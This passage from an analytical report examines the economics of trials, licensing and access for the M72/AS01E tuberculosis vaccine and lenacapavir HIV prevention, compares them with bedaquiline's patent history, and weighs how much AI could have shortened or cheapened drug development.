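A rough calculation shows why GSK did not want to pay for the trial. Discovery was already complete, so its cost no longer mattered. At the average 66 percent chance of passing Phase 3, a $550 million trial costs about $830 million per success. Adding $200 million for adjuvant production brings the total to just over $1 billion. If GSK made a profit of $1 a dose, it would have to vaccinate more than 500 million people, at two doses each, to break even, before allowing for the cost of capital.

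ProPublica argues that GSK stalled the vaccine to pursue bigger profits from Shingrix, which needed the same scarce adjuvant. GSK denies delaying the vaccine or reducing its commitment to global health. It says it cannot do everything and now concentrates on early development, leaving final trials and manufacturing to others. It also points out that a TB vaccine, unlike its other vaccines, has no large market in rich countries.

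The lack of revenue probably explains GSK's decision better than the shortage of adjuvant does, because the trial would have looked like a bad investment even with unlimited adjuvant. But this doesn't excuse the 21 months between the first results and the licence. GSK could have declined to pay for the trial and still offered terms that a government or charity could accept sooner. Because it controlled the adjuvant, it was well placed to hold out for the terms it wanted.

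The delay could lead to many more deaths from tuberculosis. The WHO estimates that a vaccine with about 50 percent efficacy could save 8.5 million lives over 25 years, an average of 340,000 a year. It would save fewer in the first years, while countries were still introducing it.

### Why the final trial is so large and slow

Phase 3 began in March 2024 and enrolled 20,000 people aged 15 to 44 at 54 sites in Indonesia, Kenya, Malawi, South Africa and Zambia. Its main purpose is to confirm the earlier result in infected people without HIV. The main analysis has to wait until 110 of them have developed laboratory-confirmed TB of the lungs.

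Dagnew, Noble and colleagues, in *Design and feasibility considerations for a phase 3 efficacy trial*, explain how the planners chose these numbers. They assumed that 18,000 infected people would take part, that 0.4 percent of those on placebo would fall ill each year, and that the vaccine would prevent 55 percent of cases. The expected number of cases a year is then roughly

N × r × (1 − E/2)

where N is the number of infected participants, r is the yearly risk without the vaccine and E is its efficacy. Dividing E by two reflects the fact that only half the participants get the vaccine. The result is about 52 cases a year, so 110 cases would take 2.1 years if everyone joined on the same day and nobody dropped out. Allowing for two years of enrolment, dropouts and bad luck, Dagnew and colleagues' simulations gave 3.5 to 4 years.

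The trial will succeed if the 95 percent confidence interval for efficacy lies entirely above 10 percent. With 110 cases, this requires a measured efficacy of about 39 percent or more. If the vaccine again prevented half of cases, the interval would run from about 26 to 66 percent, much narrower than in Phase 2b. The planners also considered a stricter test that would have ruled out an efficacy of 25 percent or less, but it would have needed 185 cases and taken 5.5 to 6 years. The easier test seems a sensible compromise for a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

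Infected people are the quickest group to study because they are more likely to fall ill. A separate trial to test whether the vaccine prevents disease in uninfected people would need about 134,800 participants, which Dagnew and colleagues consider infeasible. The phase 3 trial also includes some uninfected people and some people with HIV, mainly to check safety and immune responses. Gates MRI first ran a smaller trial in South Africa to check the vaccine was safe enough for people with HIV.

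By December 2026 the trial had finished enrolling participants and was following them for cases of tuberculosis. According to Wits RHI's *Project Brief*, 19 of the 306 participants at one Johannesburg site had left by March 2026. This is roughly the dropout rate the planners assumed. Gates MRI expects results in late 2028 and would apply for approval from 2029.

### Who will make it, and who may buy it

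In July 2026 Gates MRI chose the Serum Institute of India, which also makes the cheapest pneumococcal vaccine, to manufacture M72/AS01E. The company expects to invest more than $100 million of its own money before anyone knows whether the vaccine works (Serum Institute of India, 2026). Waiting for the results would have been safer for the company, but patients would then have had to wait through a long technology transfer after approval.

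Gates MRI will transfer only the technology for making the M72 protein. GSK will supply the adjuvant under a separate contract with the Serum Institute. The Serum Institute's new capacity for this vaccine will therefore be of little use unless GSK delivers enough adjuvant at an affordable price. A long-term contract could protect the Serum Institute, but the partners have not announced the price or the number of doses.

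In 2023 GSK and Gates MRI told ProPublica that their agreement covered enough adjuvant for research and an initial supply of the vaccine. Any more adjuvant would require further negotiation, and Gates MRI would probably have to pay to expand production. GSK said it had enough adjuvant to meet its forecasts for all its vaccines, including the TB vaccine, until 2035. It did not disclose how many people it expected to receive the TB vaccine, so it is unclear whether that supply would meet the need.

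GSK says it keeps the adjuvant to itself because it is hard to make, uneconomical to produce in more than one place and important to many of its vaccines. GSK and several independent scientists told ProPublica that replacing it would mean repeating the clinical trials, which would be slow. Jeremy Farrar, then the WHO's chief scientist, still thought it would be "very wise" to start looking for a new one. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better TB treatment, has urged the WHO to make access to the adjuvant a priority.

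The licence also leaves out some patients who need the vaccine. Gates MRI's *Research Priorities* describes it as covering most low- and middle-income countries, but GSK acknowledged in 2023 that its own rights extend to South America and Eastern Europe, which both have many people with TB. Brazil, which was willing to help pay for a trial in 2019, could end up buying the vaccine on whatever terms GSK offers.

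The partners describe affordability in poorer countries as a shared priority. This is a weaker commitment than a published price cap, and someone still has to pay for the doses. A purchase guarantee could help with both the price and the funding if donors agreed to one before the trial results arrive.

Donors have so far taken on most of the financial risk of Phase 3, and the Serum Institute has taken on some. If the vaccine works, patients in poorer countries stand to gain the most. GSK could earn money from adjuvant sales and from the countries where it kept its rights, without having paid for the final trial.

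### What AI could have shortened

More than half the time between the first results and the expected end of Phase 3 passed before the first participant joined the trial.

| Period | Length | What took the time | Where AI might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to January 2020 | 21 months | Finding a new developer and agreeing terms | Very little |
| January 2020 to March 2024 | 50 months | Safety trial in people with HIV, planning, fundraising | Choosing sites, preparing documents |
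| March 2024 to April 2025 | 13 months | Enrolment | Finding eligible volunteers |
| April 2025 to late 2028 | About 3½ years | Waiting for people to fall ill | Early markers of protection |
| From 2029 | Unknown | Applications and review | Preparing documents |

Most of the site selection and paperwork took place during the 50 months of preparation. If 40 percent of that time was avoidable delay, as Narasimhan estimates for drug development generally, AI could have saved at most 20 months. The actual saving would probably have been smaller, because the safety trial had to follow its participants for a year after their second dose, and AI could not have made donors commit $550 million.

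Enrolment finished 11 months early, according to IAVI (2025), a non-profit that helped develop the vaccine. It took 13 months instead of 24, but the average participant joined only about five and a half months sooner, so the 110th case should also come about that much sooner. The results are still expected in late 2028, perhaps because fewer people are falling ill than the planners assumed or because Gates MRI has allowed some extra time.

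AI might have made recruitment easier. At the Johannesburg site, 60 percent of the people screened could not join, so software that predicted who would qualify could have saved staff a lot of work. But even if all 20,000 people had joined on the first day, the result would have come only six or seven months earlier than at the pace of enrolment Gates MRI achieved.

After that, the wait depends on how many people are in the trial and how often they fall ill. Doubling the number of infected participants would roughly halve the follow-up time, at a much higher cost. Enrolling people with twice the usual risk would have the same effect without adding participants. AI might be able to identify such people, but the result would then be less informative about everyone else.

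Researchers could also measure infection, which is more common than disease. *Designing tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* describes such trials as feasible and relatively cheap, though they carry their own risks. They would not show whether M72/AS01E keeps people who are already infected from becoming ill, which is the main question about the vaccine.

### The search for an early marker

An early marker of protection could save far more time. If a blood test a few months after vaccination reliably showed who was protected, researchers would not have to wait years for trial participants to fall ill.

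Researchers began looking for one during Phase 2b. They measured immune responses in 300 participants, but nobody in the vaccinated half of that group developed TB, so they had no vaccinated cases to compare with those who stayed well. But 99 percent of participants had agreed to let researchers store samples for later study, according to IAVI (2019).

In November 2026, researchers at a conference in Rio de Janeiro reported that, among those participants, vaccinated people with more of one type of antibody against M72 at month six were less likely to develop TB. Treatment Action Group's *Research Round Up* calls the finding unexpected, because it pointed to antibodies rather than T cells, the immune cells that many researchers had expected to matter. The finding is promising but needs confirmation, especially since only 13 vaccinated people in Phase 2b developed TB by the trial's main definition.

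AI can help with this search by looking for patterns across thousands of genes and immune measurements. Ezediuno's *New insights* summarises a 2025 study that used machine learning to rank genes as possible markers of protection by M72/AS01E. The best model was highly accurate, but the markers still need testing in larger and more varied groups, and the study did not show that any trial could be shorter.

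Phase 3 can provide a much better test. It measures antibodies at several points, and if the vaccine works as well as the planners assumed, about 34 of the 110 cases will be in vaccinated people. A marker that passes this test will come too late to speed up M72/AS01E, but it could help developers choose among the other TB vaccines, at least 15 of which were in human trials by late 2025. The marker might not work for all of them, because many use different proteins, and regulators would need convincing evidence that it predicts protection for each new vaccine.

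## Lenacapavir: patents, licences and generic manufacture

Lenacapavir has already passed the kind of trial that M72/AS01E is still going through. Gilead Sciences sells it as an injection that protects against HIV infection for six months. Its effectiveness is widely accepted, so the debate is about who gets it and at what price.

Most people with HIV live in Africa, but enough live in rich countries that Gilead already earned most of its revenue from HIV drugs. Lenacapavir targets the capsid, the protein shell around the virus's genes. Regulators first approved it in 2022, for people whose HIV resists other drugs. Because the drug dissolves slowly after being injected under the skin, Gilead also tested it as pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Until then, most people on PrEP took a daily pill.

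### The PURPOSE trials

Gilead compared the injection with daily pills in two large randomised trials. Effective PrEP already existed, so giving anyone only a placebo would have been unethical. The researchers instead estimated the yearly rate of HIV infection without PrEP by testing everyone who volunteered and using a blood test that identifies recent infections.

| | PURPOSE 1 | PURPOSE 2 |
|---|---|---|
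| Participants | Young women | Men, transgender people and non-binary people who have sex with partners assigned male at birth |
| Countries | South Africa, Uganda | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand, United States |
| Infections on lenacapavir | 0 of 2,134 | 2 of 2,180 |
| Infections on Truvada pills | 16 of 1,068 | 9 of 1,086 |
| Infections on Descovy pills | 39 of 2,136 | Not tested |
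| Infections per 100 people a year: lenacapavir | 0 | 0.10 |
| Infections per 100 people a year: Truvada | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| Infections per 100 people a year: no PrEP (estimate) | 2.41 | 2.37 |

Lenacapavir cut infections by 100 percent in PURPOSE 1 and 96 percent in PURPOSE 2, compared with no PrEP. Although no one given lenacapavir in PURPOSE 1 was infected, the true rate could be as high as 0.19 infections per 100 people a year, which is still less than a tenth of the rate without PrEP. Gilead ended the blinded part of both trials early because the results were so clear. In July, allAfrica (2026) reported later data showing almost no new infections.

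The pills did badly in PURPOSE 1 largely because many of the women did not take them every day. The trial therefore shows that an injection works better than daily pills in ordinary life, which matters more to a health ministry than whether the molecule is more potent.

### One drug at $40 and $28,218

The US list price for prevention is $28,218 a year, according to MSF's *Gilead’s Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025). MSF cites research estimating that production costs under $100, falling to around $40 at large scale, including a 30 percent profit. In September 2025 two Indian manufacturers agreed to sell generic injections for about $40 a year from 2027. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2025) announced that one of them, Dr. Reddy's, also agreed to charge no more than $17 for the tablets people take when they start.

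| Price or cost | Dollars a year | Multiple of the generic price |
|---|---|---|
| US list price, treatment of resistant HIV | $42,250 | 1,056 |
| US list price, prevention | $28,218 | 705 |
| Estimated production cost before large-scale production | Under $100 | Under 2.5 |
| Generic, first year with starting tablets | Up to $57 | 1.4 |
| Generic, later years | $40 | 1 |

The US list price for prevention is at least 282 times the estimated cost of production. American insurers usually negotiate discounts, so the real gap is smaller, but even half the list price would be 353 times the generic price.

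Lenacapavir is a complicated molecule, but it can be this cheap because people need so little of it. A year of injections contains less than two grams of the drug, compared with about 180 grams of active ingredients in a year of Truvada.

Value for money differs just as widely. In PURPOSE 2, the injection prevented 0.83 more infections per 100 people a year than Truvada, so about 120 people would have to switch for a year to prevent one extra infection. Their injections would cost about $3.4 million at the US list price, before subtracting the cost of the pills. CHAI says the generic injection will cost about the same as daily pills, so the extra protection is almost free in countries that can buy it.

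To see how the benefit is divided, suppose 1,000 people who would otherwise take no preventive drug use lenacapavir for a year and avoid 24 infections. In the table, each avoided infection is worth $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in the United States, counting both better health and savings on treatment. These values are invented, and the gap between them reflects what each health system can afford.

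| Party | Poor country, generic at $40 | United States, list price |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and health services (health and savings) | $120,000 | $24 million |
| Whoever buys the drug | –$40,000 | –$28.2 million |
| Generic maker | $9,000 | – |
| Gilead, before research costs | $0 | $28.1 million |
| Total | $89,000 | $23.9 million |

The generic maker captures about 10 percent of the benefit. At the full list price, Gilead captures more than 100 percent of the benefit, which leaves American buyers worse off than they would be without the drug. At half that price, Gilead's share falls to 59 percent.

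### What the licences allow

Gilead holds patents on lenacapavir in many countries. The main ones expire between 2034 and 2037, and others may last until 2038, according to the Medicines Patent Pool. In October 2024, before applying for approval of lenacapavir as PrEP anywhere, Gilead announced voluntary licences with six generic manufacturers: Dr. Reddy's, Emcure, Hetero and Mylan in India, Eva Pharma in Egypt, and Ferozsons in Pakistan. Gilead (2024) described the 120 countries where these manufacturers may sell as "high-incidence, resource-limited", and most have low or lower-middle incomes. Gilead also picked 18 of these countries, which have about 70 percent of the HIV burden in the licensed area, to receive its own product first. Most of the 18 are in Africa, and the rest are the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

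The manufacturers pay no royalties and receive Gilead's know-how. In return, Gilead's *Lenacapavir License Agreement* (2024) lets the company use their improvements for free. The manufacturers may sell lenacapavir only for PrEP and for patients whose HIV is resistant to many other drugs, and they may not combine it with another medicine. The ban on combinations could become important because about 32 million people take HIV treatment, far more than use PrEP. If lenacapavir becomes part of a standard long-acting treatment, the current licences will not cover it.

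MSF objects to several practical terms. A supplier that also serves Gilead must first confirm that it can meet Gilead's needs for the next 12 months. Manufacturers must put a serial number on every pack and trace where it goes, which MSF thinks could put patients' privacy at risk and make it harder to treat people who cross borders. Gilead has a reason to want tracing, because smugglers could profit from moving a $40 drug to places where it sells for $28,218.

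### The countries left out

The licences exclude 26 middle-income countries and territories, by MSF's count. Eleven are in Latin America, seven in Europe (counting Türkiye), six in the Middle East and North Africa, and two, China and Malaysia, in Asia. Four of the excluded countries, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru, hosted PURPOSE 2. Gilead promised continued access to trial participants, but not to other people in those countries.

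Drug companies routinely leave Brazil out of HIV licences because it is an upper-middle-income country, according to EATG's *Countries in Latin America and the Caribbean helped build the future*. Income cannot be the whole explanation, because South Africa and Thailand are also upper-middle-income countries and are on Gilead's list. South Africa has the world's largest HIV epidemic, so leaving it out would have caused an outcry. Gilead's most likely reason for excluding Brazil and Mexico is that it expects their governments to pay far more than $40. In July 2026 Brazil's health minister, Alexandre Padilha, said that talks with Gilead had stalled over price.

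Ten of the excluded countries had no lenacapavir patent in force when MSF checked. In principle anyone could sell a generic there, but the licence reserves all sales outside the 120 countries to Gilead, so the six licensed companies, which are best prepared to make one, probably cannot sell it there. The same clause weakens compulsory licensing, in which a government allows generic production without the patent holder's consent. Colombia and Malaysia, both excluded from the lenacapavir licences, have issued compulsory licences for other Gilead or HIV drugs. Either could issue one for lenacapavir, but it would have to find a manufacturer that has not signed with Gilead.

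Even countries on the list may not get to make the drug. The Health Justice Initiative (2024), a South African group, complained that South Africa would have to import it. In early 2026, South Africa's National AIDS Council invited local companies to apply to make the drug and planned to send Gilead a shortlist.

### What generic makers needed besides permission

Lenacapavir is harder to copy than most pills because manufacturers have to build a large molecule in many steps, then turn it into a sterile, highly concentrated injection. Gilead chose companies that had made its drugs before and transferred its technology to them, which spared them some of the trial and error.

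Generic manufacturers also needed regulatory approval. Gilead waived its US regulatory exclusivity so that the FDA could give generics tentative approval, which means that they meet US standards but patents still keep them off the US market. Donors can then buy them for other countries. Dr. Reddy's received this approval in October 2026, according to *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) by Unitaid, an international agency that pays to bring new health products to poorer countries. This was only 16 months after the FDA approved Gilead's own product for prevention (Cullinan, 2026, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*). The WHO was also reviewing two generics under its own quality scheme, and each country still has to register them.

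A manufacturer must pay for all this before it has any orders. Unitaid funded financial, technical and regulatory help for Dr. Reddy's. The Gates Foundation (2025) gave Hetero upfront money (push funding) and volume guarantees (pull funding). The guarantees matter because the $40 price depends on large-scale production, and a company that builds for millions of users will lose money if it gets only a few hundred thousand.

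Access also depends on funding to buy the doses. The Global Fund, which pays for HIV, TB and malaria programmes, and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, first promised enough lenacapavir for two million people. In April 2026 they raised this to three million by 2028. UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV programme, says at least 20 million people will need some form of PrEP by 2030. At $40 per person per year, lenacapavir would cost $120 million a year for three million people and $800 million for 20 million. Even $800 million is modest for a drug this effective, but UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that international HIV aid fell by 18 percent in 2025.

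These efforts nearly left out the starting tablets. New users take four tablets over two days to reach a protective drug level quickly. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that one licensed manufacturer did not plan to make the tablets and another was still months from applying for approval. Gilead told campaigners that generic supply was now the licensees' responsibility. Someone who stays on lenacapavir for five years will need $200 of injections but at most $17 of tablets, so each company would rather another made the tablets. Without the tablets, clinics could keep treating people who had already started but could not enrol anyone new under the approved regimen. A donor could solve this cheaply by guaranteeing to buy the tablets too.

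### Who had received it by late 2026

Gilead's own product reached Africa in November 2025, five months after US approval. Zambia and Eswatini began using it within weeks. By the end of April 2026, about 11,000 people in eight countries had started using it, according to CHAI's *Flash Market Update* (2026). By July the number had risen to nearly 66,000, and aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* lists nine countries: Eswatini, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

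According to UNAIDS, 175,000 people in nine sub-Saharan countries had started lenacapavir by October 2026. In early November, CHAI's chief executive gave a lower figure of more than 125,000, perhaps based on older country reports. Even the UNAIDS figure is less than a third of the 600,000 starts that donors planned to support in 2026, and under 1 percent of the 20 million people who will need PrEP.

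Supply was a large part of the problem. Eswatini had to hold back 10,000 doses for people due a second injection, and new starts in Mozambique fell when stocks ran low, although demand stayed high. Generics should ease these shortages. The first generic shipment reached Zambia in November 2026, and another was due in Uganda within days, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

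Donors also influence who gets the drug. The US government strongly recommends giving priority to pregnant and breastfeeding women, although an official quoted in Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* says there is no formal restriction. In countries where HIV spreads mainly among gay men, sex workers or people who inject drugs, this priority could waste much of the drug's benefit. MSF cites a UNAIDS model of the Philippines in which reaching 58 percent of these groups, about 2 percent of the population, would prevent 45 percent of new infections.

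### Gilead's case and the critics'

Gilead argues that high prices in rich countries pay for research, including on the many drugs that fail. In 2024 it spent about $5.9 billion of its roughly $28.8 billion in revenue on research. Its better argument is that it signed the licences early, eight and a half months before the FDA approved lenacapavir for prevention. If it had waited for approval and Dr. Reddy's had then worked at the same pace, the first generic would have arrived in mid-2027. Gilead's *Accelerating Global Access to Lenacapavir* adds that the company expanded its factories before it knew whether regulators would approve the drug, and that it is supplying up to three million people at no profit.

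Nobody outside the deal can check the last claim, because Gilead and its buyers have not disclosed the price. MSF says this secrecy makes it harder for governments to plan and negotiate. aidsmap's *Manufacturer’s plans for equitable access to twice-yearly PrEP under fire* reports that other critics, including the researchers Andrew Hill and Francois Venter, want Gilead to widen the licences and say countries should consider compulsory licences if it refuses.

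Gilead's defence of high prices is much stronger for the United States than for Brazil or Peru, because American revenue is large enough to influence what companies develop. If 200,000 people in the excluded countries each brought in $400 a year, Gilead would earn $80 million, or about 0.3 percent of its 2024 revenue. Losing that would hardly change its research budget, and Kyle and McGahan found no reliable sign that patents in poorer countries attract research. Gilead may be more worried that a $40 price in Brazil would lead richer countries to demand a discount. That is a real commercial risk, but it has little to do with whether Gilead needs Brazilian sales to fund research.

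The critics are therefore right about the exclusions, but the licences are still much better than having none. Without the licences, most of the 120 countries would probably have depended on Gilead's own supply until the 2030s.

### Bedaquiline took a different route

Bedaquiline, Johnson & Johnson's pill for drug-resistant tuberculosis, became cheaper through a patent challenge. The FDA approved the drug in 2012. Its main patent was due to expire in July 2023, but the company had applied in India for a second patent, on a particular salt of the drug, that would have lasted until 2027. Two tuberculosis survivors, Nandita Venkatesan and Phumeza Tisile, opposed the application, and the Indian patent office rejected it in March 2023.

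That July, Johnson & Johnson agreed to let the Global Drug Facility, which buys tuberculosis medicines for many countries, supply generics even in most poorer countries where it still held a second patent. In the facility's next round of bidding, Johnson & Johnson cut its price for a six-month course by 55 percent, from $289 to $130. The Indian company Lupin offered its generic at $194. The patent decision and the supply deal came too close together to separate their effects, but Johnson & Johnson's low bid suggests that the prospect of competition had a strong effect.

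| | Lenacapavir for PrEP | Bedaquiline |
|---|---|---|
| From US approval to the first generics for poorer countries | About 1½ years | More than 10 years |
| What let generic makers in | Voluntary licences | Patent expiry, a rejected patent and a supply deal |
| Who may make it | Six companies chosen by Gilead | Any company, where no patent applies |
| Main gap | 26 middle-income countries | Some countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia |

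Licences brought generics much sooner than a successful patent challenge would have, but Gilead decided who could buy the generics. A successful challenge opens the market to every manufacturer in the country. The two routes can also complement each other. Campaigners have challenged lenacapavir patents in India, and if they win, Indian companies without a licence could make the drug for countries where no patent is in force.

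### If discovery had been free

If AI had found lenacapavir at no cost, and the patents and buyers had stayed the same, Gilead would have saved roughly $114 million. An average anti-infective costs $379 million to develop, according to Sertkaya and colleagues, and discovery accounts for about 30 percent of a typical drug's cost. Gilead could earn $114 million by selling a year of injections to about 4,000 Americans at the list price, or 8,000 at half price.

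If AI had made lenacapavir cheaper to discover, almost all of the saving would have gone to Gilead. The company sets its US price according to what insurers will pay, regardless of what it has already spent on discovery. The $40 generic price depends on manufacturing costs and guaranteed orders. Brazil would still be excluded from the generic licence, and Mozambique would still have run short of doses in 2026.

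Free discovery could help buyers indirectly by bringing in rivals, since Gilead's patents do not stop another company from developing a different drug. In Sweden, competition cut the cost of hepatitis C treatment by more than 90 percent while the patents were still in force. Merck already has a monthly PrEP pill in Phase 3 trials. But a rival would still have to pay for trials, and lenacapavir's success makes those harder because so few people taking it become infected. At 0.10 infections per 100 people a year, a trial would have to follow about 50,000 people on lenacapavir for a year to see 50 infections among them. Researchers could instead compare a new drug with an estimated rate of infection, as Gilead did, but would still need thousands of volunteers.

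Cheaper discovery would matter more if it changed who owned the patent. Under ASAP's rules for its coronavirus drug, for example, generic companies could get licences for every low- and middle-income country, including Brazil.
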